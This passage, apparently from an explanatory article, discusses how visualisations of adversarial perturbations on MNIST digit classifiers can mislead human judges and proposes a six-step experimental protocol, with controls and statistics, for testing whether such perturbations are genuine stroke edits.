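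People can't judge by eye how far an image is from the manifold. Speckle that changes every pixel by 0.01 has an L2 length of only 0.28 and can be invisible, although nearly all of it points off the manifold. Moving the tail of a 9 is an obvious change, with a length of about 5.7, but the result can be an ordinary 9, still on the manifold. People's impressions of how much an image has changed don't correspond to a norm either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm fitted human perception, and neither did several alternatives, including a measure based on a network's internal representation.

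The change people see in a perturbed digit may not be what fooled the network. An attack may dim part of a loop and also add faint speckle, and people can't tell from the image which change caused the error. Finding out requires testing the network on each change separately.

Faint strokes are the hardest to judge. A grey line of brightness 0.3 across the opening of a 6 might look like a light touch of the pen or like a mark that no pen would leave. A reader can see that the line resembles a stroke but doesn't know how often such strokes occur in MNIST. Finding out would require searching the real digits for lines that are equally faint, long and wide.

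### How pictures mislead

Contrast stretching can make perturbations of very different sizes look equally strong. In Shamir and colleagues' digit perturbations, the part normal to the manifold is typically more than three times as long as the tangent part, but stretching each part separately to the full range from black to white hides this difference.

Clipping, which keeps every pixel between black and white, can make random noise take on the shape of the digit it is added to. Suppose we add 0.3 to a random half of an image's pixels and subtract 0.3 from the rest. Black pixels can't get darker and white pixels can't get brighter, so after clipping the black pixels have risen by 0.15 on average and the white ones have fallen by 0.15. The perturbation now contains a negative of the digit. Menn and colleagues noticed this effect in photographs and left their perturbations unclipped to avoid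 it. It should be stronger in MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white.

Researchers can also get a convincing picture by choosing which examples to show. If one perturbation in ten resembled the right stroke edit by accident, an experiment with 200 digits would supply 20 good illustrations. Dujmović and colleagues showed the effect of such choices using two sets of patterns that a network classified with equal confidence. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the patterns that earlier participants had picked as most like the category, but below chance for those picked as least like it.

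People also find shapes in noise, especially when they know what to look for. Someone who knows that the network classified the image as a 7 will search the speckle for a horizontal bar. Using a network as the judge doesn't remove this problem. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the averaging study, tested four networks trained on small photographs on random noise. One classified all of it as cats, and another classified all of it as birds. If the first network had judged the perturbations of cat photographs, it could have labelled every one of them a cat without detecting any shape.

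Finally, a viewer may judge the perturbation instead of the image. For example, the averaged perturbation of a 1 shows a clear 7. That 7 is what the networks' perturbations have in common, but the attacked image also contains the 1, possibly at much higher contrast. A viewer needs to see the whole image to judge whether the digit's true label has changed.

### A protocol for testing stroke edits

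*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides guidelines for studies in which people judge attacked images. Participants must pass a comprehension test before rating 50 real and 50 attacked photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", with six attention checks mixed in. In studies with 346 participants, none of the six attacks tested produced photographs that people rated as equivalent to real ones.

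The guidelines also correct the common mistake of treating a nonsignificant difference between real and attacked images as evidence that people judge them alike, when the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues instead set a margin in advance (0.2 points on their scale) and test whether the difference is smaller than that. A digit study could do the same with the share of people who name the original digit.

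Their question is whether an image looks altered, so a test of stroke edits needs a different task. A suitable experiment could have six steps:

1. **Choose the digits before seeing any results.** Draw 20 test digits at random, two from each class, and attack each one towards all nine wrong digits. This gives 180 images per network. Let the attack go some way past the decision boundary, because otherwise removing almost any part of the perturbation would restore the original answer.
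2. **Make two controls for each perturbation.** For the whole perturbation, use random noise of the same L2 length over the same pixels. For its tangent part, project the noise onto the same tangent directions and rescale it to the same length. The second control is necessary because projection makes even noise look like strokes.
3. **Get the true labels from people.** Show the attacked images at normal contrast, mixed with as many unaltered digits, as Jacobsen and colleagues did. Ask which digit each one is, and allow "more than one" and "none". Collect at least 20 answers per image, and analyse images separately if people chose a new digit or disagreed.
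4. **Ask other people to guess the target.** Show them the perturbations, tangent parts and controls in random order, all magnified by the same factor and without clipping. They should know the original digit but not the target or the kind of picture, and choose among the nine other digits.
5. **Find out which part flips the classifier.** Have another group outline any stroke that changed between the original and attacked images. Give the classifier only the changes inside the outline, then only those outside it, and then the inside changes shuffled among the same pixels. Repeat the test with all three at equal L2 length.
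6. **Publish every image and answer.** Report the average agreement and its spread across images, not just how many people or images beat chance.

With 20 answers for each of 180 images, each condition would have 3,600 answers. If these were independent, the standard error of a difference between 16% and 11% would be about 0.8 percentage points. Answers about the same image are not independent, so the uncertainty would be larger, and the analysis should treat both images and people as random samples. The study should also recruit many more people than it needs, since Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their 400 participants for failing check trials.

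The right baseline for the guessing task is projected noise, not the one-in-nine rate for blind guessing. If people named the target equally often from projected noise and from the real tangent parts of the perturbations, the stroke-like appearance would come from the projection. If they did better with the real tangent parts, the perturbations would contain information about the target digit. That information would be a cause of the error only if the outlined changes also flipped the classifier's prediction and the shuffled ones did so less often.
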